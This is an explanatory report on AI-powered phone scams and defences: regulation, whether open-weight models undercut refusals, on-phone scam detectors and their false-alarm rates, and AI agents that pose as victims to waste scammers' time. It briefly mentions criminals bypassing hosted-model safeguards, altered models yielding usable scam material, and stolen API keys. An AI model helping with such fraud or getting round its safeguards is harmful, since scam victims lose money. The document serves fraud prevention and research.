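Criminals can get around a check on the customer's identity by using a front man or a shell company, as scammers did to obtain local phone numbers in Singapore. Permission to speak for a particular company would be harder to fake. A voice-agent platform could keep a list of the banks, exchanges and wallet makers that criminals often imitate, and ask the real company before running any agent in its name. Outsourcing firms would need written permission from each client. Singapore's register of sender names applied a similar rule to texts, and scams that began with a text became much rarer.

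In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law, so callers who use them generally need the consent of the person called. A month earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried them, paid $1 million. Lingo had given the calls the highest caller-verification grade, an A, without checking that the customer had the right to use the number.

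The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Fraudsters are unlikely to obey this rule. Even if they did, it might not protect customers much, since many participants in the 2024 phone study gave the secret to a caller they said they had recognised as an AI.

Consent rules also don't cover cases where the customer calls a fake support number. These laws probably work more by pressuring companies such as Lingo, which can lose money and customers if they carry illegal calls, than by deterring criminals.

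### Whether open-weight models make refusals pointless

The main objection to relying on refusals is that they only send criminals to other models, especially open-weight ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't ban the user or take the model back. In Squire's test, the five models with little or no safety behaviour were all open-weight. The two altered models that gave Mai and colleagues the most usable material were open-weight too. Determined criminals can also bypass the safeguards of hosted models.

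The objection implies a limit on how much refusals can add to h. Suppose a criminal who can't use a leading voice model instead runs an open-weight one that costs twice as much per call.

| Who talks | Cost per conversation | People who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted voice model | $0.50 | 5 | $3,750 |
| Open-weight model, equally persuasive | $1.00 | 5 | $3,500 |
| Open-weight model, slightly less persuasive | $1.00 | 4 | $2,300 |
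| Human caller | $5.00 | 5 | $1,500 |

If the substitute is as good, the refusal costs him only $250. If the substitute loses him one payer in five, the refusal costs him $1,450, mostly because he persuades fewer people. Refusals therefore do little unless the models without them are worse at the job. Squire's results suggest that open-weight models are already good enough for a typed scam about garden furniture. They don't show whether one could handle a phone call with a suspicious bank customer as well as OpenAI's voice model.

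Hosted models still seem to have an advantage for criminals. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI used ChatGPT daily, although open-weight models were available. The insiders also said their bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Fear of monitoring can evidently drive some criminals away from a provider without any bans, but these syndicates evidently did not fear OpenAI enough to stop using ChatGPT.

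Most criminals can't build their own models, according to Security Affairs' *Google*, an article on the company's findings about the misuse of Gemini. Xanthorox, sold to criminals as a private, custom-built AI, actually ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. The article also describes a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a hosted model and charge it to the owner's account. Criminals would have little reason to buy these keys if free models worked equally well for them. But the findings date from February 2026 and cover hacking as well as fraud, so hosted models may now have less of an advantage for scam calls than the findings suggest.

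A company can still monitor the use of an open-weight model, because running a large model takes expensive hardware that many users rent. Squire accessed all ten models, including the ones anyone can download, through hosting companies. A host can look for 500 nearly identical support calls just as OpenAI can, though a small host competing on price has less reason to. A criminal with his own hardware avoids this monitoring.

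A fraudster can use an open-weight model for the voice and the script, but he still needs a phone number, and the phone company that carries his calls can refuse him an account or cut him off. The most durable control therefore lies with companies that don't make models. Phone companies don't have this control over scams run through chat apps, where the fraudster needs only an account, but WhatsApp and Telegram can refuse or close that account.

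## Detecting scam calls and wasting scammers' time

A gang that runs an open-weight model can avoid a provider's monitoring, but defenders can use cheap models too. A model on the customer's phone can follow a call and warn of fraud in time for the customer to hang up. Another can pose as a victim, keep the scammer talking and find out where he wants the money sent. In the profit equation, warnings lower s, the share of engaged people who pay. Fake victims also lower s because they never pay, and they raise h, the cost of a conversation, by keeping the scammer on the line.

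### How a phone recognises a scam call

The phone turns both sides' speech into text. After each turn, a model reads the transcript so far and judges whether the call looks like fraud. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested this method with five language models on two sets of Chinese transcripts. One set came from recordings of real calls on video sites. The other was synthetic, and its honest calls deliberately included words common in scams, such as "payment".

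On the real recordings, the models caught at least 98% of the scams, and at least 94% of the calls they flagged were scams. On the synthetic calls, they caught about as many scams but raised far more false alarms. GPT-4 caught every scam but judged only 85% of all calls correctly. If half the synthetic calls were scams, GPT-4 flagged about 30% of the honest ones, Baidu's ERNIE about 42%, and ByteDance's Doubao about 6%.

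A single word could trigger a warning. In one legitimate call, the detector reported fraud after an airline agent rebooking a flight mentioned payment of the change fee. Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation, which cut ERNIE's false alarms from 42% to about 17%. But the models missed more scams and gave some warnings later. In a call from a fake police officer, the warning came at the tenth utterance instead of the sixth, after he had asked for identity card details. A support impersonator may need only one login code, so such a delay could make the warning useless.

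A detector doesn't need to analyse the caller's voice. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* that seven models detected scams better from transcripts of 100 calls than from the audio, and that correcting the transcripts by hand made little difference. A criminal's choice of voice or accent should therefore have little effect on a detector that uses transcripts.

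### Why real fraud departments trigger warnings

Like a scammer, a bank's fraud department phones customers unexpectedly, mentions a suspicious payment and asks them to act quickly. Its calls differ from scam calls mainly in what the caller eventually asks for.

*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on generated pairs of Chinese calls that begin the same way, after which one becomes a fraud and the other a lawful service call. Three simple classifiers scored 1.0 at separating fraud from ordinary phone calls, but only 0.65 to 0.68 at separating it from the paired lawful calls. Larger models then judged two monthly sets of 900 spoken calls each, two-thirds of them fraudulent. No model averaged more than 66.7% accuracy, which a model could get by labeling every call a fraud, and many did roughly that. Ten human experts agreed with the correct label only 79% of the time.

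Training a model on a particular scam can help a great deal. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Korean police records of calls from fake prosecutors and an equal number of generated examples of real police summonses. Three commercial models wrongly flagged about half of the summonses on average, while a small model trained on such calls flagged about 2%. But the legitimate examples all came from one scenario, which is much easier to learn than the full range of calls a bank makes.

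### How many warnings would be wrong

Suppose 10,000 customers receive a call about a security problem with their account, and one call in 50 is a scam. That makes 200 scams and 9,800 legitimate calls. The table applies to these calls the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured on the synthetic calls.

| Detector | Scams caught | Honest calls flagged | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Share of warnings that are wrong |
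|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 30% | 200 | 2,940 | 94% |
| ERNIE, allowed to wait | 94% | 17% | 188 | 1,666 | 90% |
| Doubao | 98% | 6% | 196 | 588 | 75% |

Even the best of these detectors would be wrong in three out of four warnings, because honest calls are far more common than scams. For half of its warnings to be right, it would have to flag only about 2% of honest calls. A newer system's false-alarm rate was closer to Doubao's than to 2%. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports five false alarms in 76 honest conversations that resembled scams, or 6.6%. None of the five was among the ten genuine bank alerts, but with so few alerts tested, the false-alarm rate for them could be as high as one in four.

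The result depends heavily on the share of calls that are scams. If a data leak raised that share to half, 77% of GPT-4's warnings would be right. A detector is therefore most useful to customers whose details criminals already have.

The South Korean phone company KT has run a scam-call detector since January 2025. Star News Korea (2026) reports KT's estimate that the detector prevented 3,000 frauds among more than 46.8 million calls that year, or one in about 15,600. If it had wrongly flagged 0.1% of calls, it would have given nearly 47,000 false warnings, about 16 for each fraud it prevented.

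KT also says the detector's accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.2% during the year. These figures probably don't measure accuracy across all calls, because a 2.8% error rate would mean more than a million mistakes a year. According to Commsrisk, the 90.3% came from 1,528 calls that KT could verify. Asia Business Daily reports that some false alarms came from ordinary calls about bills and debt collection.

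A false alarm does little harm if the customer only hangs up and checks in the company's app, but more if the phone ends the call automatically. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) advises against automatic blocking for this reason. Android's automatic hang-up on bank impostors avoids the problem because it checks with the bank's app instead of judging the conversation. The greater danger is that customers who see many false alarms switch the detector off.

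### What a warning does to the listener

Kim and colleagues also tested whether warnings make people more suspicious. They had 98 participants listen to a scripted call from a fake prosecutor. One group got no help, and a second got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. At each stage of the call, the third group got a prediction of what the caller would say next.

When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 without help, 6.0 with the single warning and 6.3 with the predictions. At the last stage, the scores were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning has only a temporary effect, because that group did not differ significantly from the group without help. But the single warning came only at the fourth of five stages, so a comparison over the whole call understates its effect. After it appeared, the two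 groups with help had similar scores. The experiment is better evidence for warning people when the caller asks for something than for explaining the scam throughout the call.

Participants knew that the caller might be a scammer, and none of them had money at stake. Even if a warning makes someone suspicious, they may not hang up, because a real scammer can respond to it, for example with forged court documents.

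### Detectors already on phones

Google's Scam Detection analyses calls on the phone itself and warns the user with a sound, a vibration and a message. It never runs on calls with saved contacts. By December 2026 it was available on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026).

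Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes how a scam warning on his phone helped an IT professional in California. A caller who seemed to be from his bank knew his name and address and spoke of a suspicious charge. When the warning appeared, he hung up, checked the bank's app and found no such charge. Google chose this story to promote the feature, but it illustrates how even a fallible warning can work by making someone pause and check.

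Users have to switch Scam Detection on, which limits its effect on criminals. If one customer in ten used a perfect detector and always heeded its warnings, the invented campaign would lose a tenth of its payers. If the campaign used a voice agent, its profit would drop from $3,750 to $3,150.

In South Korea, Samsung and the three large phone companies offer similar warnings. SK Telecom's app doesn't analyze calls from saved contacts or registered business numbers, according to Financial News (2025). This should prevent many false alarms, but a scammer who spoofs a registered number might also avoid analysis.

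Korean companies are also combining phone warnings with bank data. KT planned to link its detector to the online bank K-Bank, which could then suspend withdrawals. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus and KB Kookmin Bank Use AI Call App "ixi-O"* describes a similar agreement to match suspicious calls with unusual transactions. Combining the two checks can remove most false alarms. If the bank's own check flagged 70% of the scam payments but only 1% of the honest customers, and the two systems made their mistakes independently, about 140 right warnings and 29 wrong ones would remain of GPT-4's 3,140 in the table. About one in six would then be wrong.

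Other protections work without recognising a scam. During calls with unknown contacts, Android stops users from turning off its malware protection or enabling accessibility services, and Google is now adding developer options to the list. Pogorelec reports that Android also blanks out login fields and payment screens during screen sharing, and that Google is extending this protection to Chrome. These blocks make it harder for a fake support agent to take control of a phone, however persuasive he is.

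Google's Call Screen can question unknown callers before the phone's owner picks up. On the newest Pixel phones in the United States, it now asks follow-up questions when callers give vague answers. A gang's voice agent may therefore have to get past another model before it reaches a person, which would lower e, the share of contacts who engage.

### Models that pose as victims

*Game of Phones* (2026) points out that a scammer loses almost nothing when he is blocked, because he can move on to the next target. Scambaiters try to waste his time by pretending to fall for the fraud. Volunteers have long done this by hand, and a chatbot called Lenny stalled phone scammers with recorded phrases. Language models can hold real conversations with many scammers at once.

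Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that corresponded with scammers by email for five months. A ChatGPT model wrote as ten invented people, and an operator reviewed each message before sending it. The system contacted 2,638 addresses that spam traps and other scambaiting platforms had linked to scams. 1,285 scammers (49%) replied, and 466 (17.7% of all the addresses) revealed financial details such as the number of a mule account, which is a bank account criminals use to move stolen money.

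Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days and eight messages. Operators could edit the model's suggestions on 34 of the days but sent 69% of those suggestions unchanged, so automation could probably replace much of the human work. The study counted disclosures, but didn't measure how many accounts banks closed or how much money the closures saved.

Engaging support impersonators would reveal fewer payment accounts than engaging email scammers. An email scammer who wants a transfer has to say where to send it, but a support impersonator needs only a login code to take over an account. A caller who wants coins moved to a "safe" wallet does reveal an address, but he can use a new one each time. Decoy wallets might work better, since thieves emptied 35 of the 100 that Acharya and colleagues handed over. Defenders could trace the stolen coins towards an exchange where the thief cashes out.

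### What an hour of wasted time costs

Suppose the invented campaign's list includes 250 baiting agents, each of which keeps the scammer talking for an hour. The 500 ordinary conversations still take place, and five people still pay.

| | Human callers, $10 an hour | Voice agent, $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per conversation (h), before → after | $5.00 → $6.67 | $0.50 → $1.33 |
| Share of engaged people who pay (s), before → after | 1% → 0.67% | 1% → 0.67% |
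| Profit, before → after | $1,500 → −$1,000 | $3,750 → $3,000 |
| Cost to the defender | $750 | $750 |

The defender's agents also cost $3 an hour. They put the gang with human callers out of business, but the gang with a voice agent loses only as much as the defender spends, so the defender would have to spend as much as that gang's entire profit to wipe it out.

Baiters can do more damage by discovering the accounts scammers use. If banks use that information to stop a third of the payments, the share the criminal keeps (k) falls from 60% to 40%, and the automated campaign's profit drops from $3,750 to $1,750.

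*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study what happens when scammers and scambaiters both use AI agents. In the model, the scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a victim or a baiter. After each turn, he revises his estimate based on the replies, then decides whether to continue, test the other party or quit. Time spent on a baiter costs him money, and he loses any account he reveals to one.

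When the researchers cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the share of baiters who obtained an account rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, because the scammer had little reason to quit a doubtful conversation. Cheap models therefore make wasting scammers' time less effective and gathering accounts more effective.

The scammer in the model started to lose money when 55–60% of his contacts were baiters. Baiters collected the most accounts when they made up about 45% of contacts, because a scammer who meets more of them quits sooner. Satyam and colleagues warn that these thresholds describe the model and are not forecasts. A gang with a stolen customer list would probably meet far fewer baiters, unless the company had planted fake customers in its records. A scammer's first call to a fake customer would also alert the company to the leak.

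In all the simulated campaigns, the scammer ran out of bank accounts first, largely because of the assumption that he starts with 50 and can't replace them. Better detection of baiters would help him, and at its maximum it cut the disclosure rate from 22.9% to 2.4%. Defenders can respond by making their agents behave more like real victims. In the model, defenders gained when both sides improved at the same pace.

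### Privacy and legal limits

A detector has to listen to private calls, including the words of people who never agreed to it. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that the phone does all the processing, stores no audio or transcript, and beeps to tell both sides that the feature is on. GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025) describes a detector from LG Uplus that doesn't send call audio off the phone either.

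Recognising particular speakers raises further legal questions. KT needed approval from South Korea's privacy regulator for a version that identifies speakers and detects artificial voices, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment*. Checking callers against a list of known criminals' voices would also do little to stop a voice agent, which can change its voice for every call.

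Scambaiters have to avoid entrapping people or deceiving innocent ones. Siadati and colleagues say the company that ran their system followed American law, contacted only addresses with strong links to scams, and passed what it learned to banks and the authorities. Phone baiting would need more care, because a scammer may display a number that belongs to someone else. Answering calls on decoy numbers is safer than calling suspects back.

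Banks also need to check the accounts that baiters report. Satyam and colleagues note that criminals recruit many account holders through job offers or romance scams, and these people may know nothing about the fraud.
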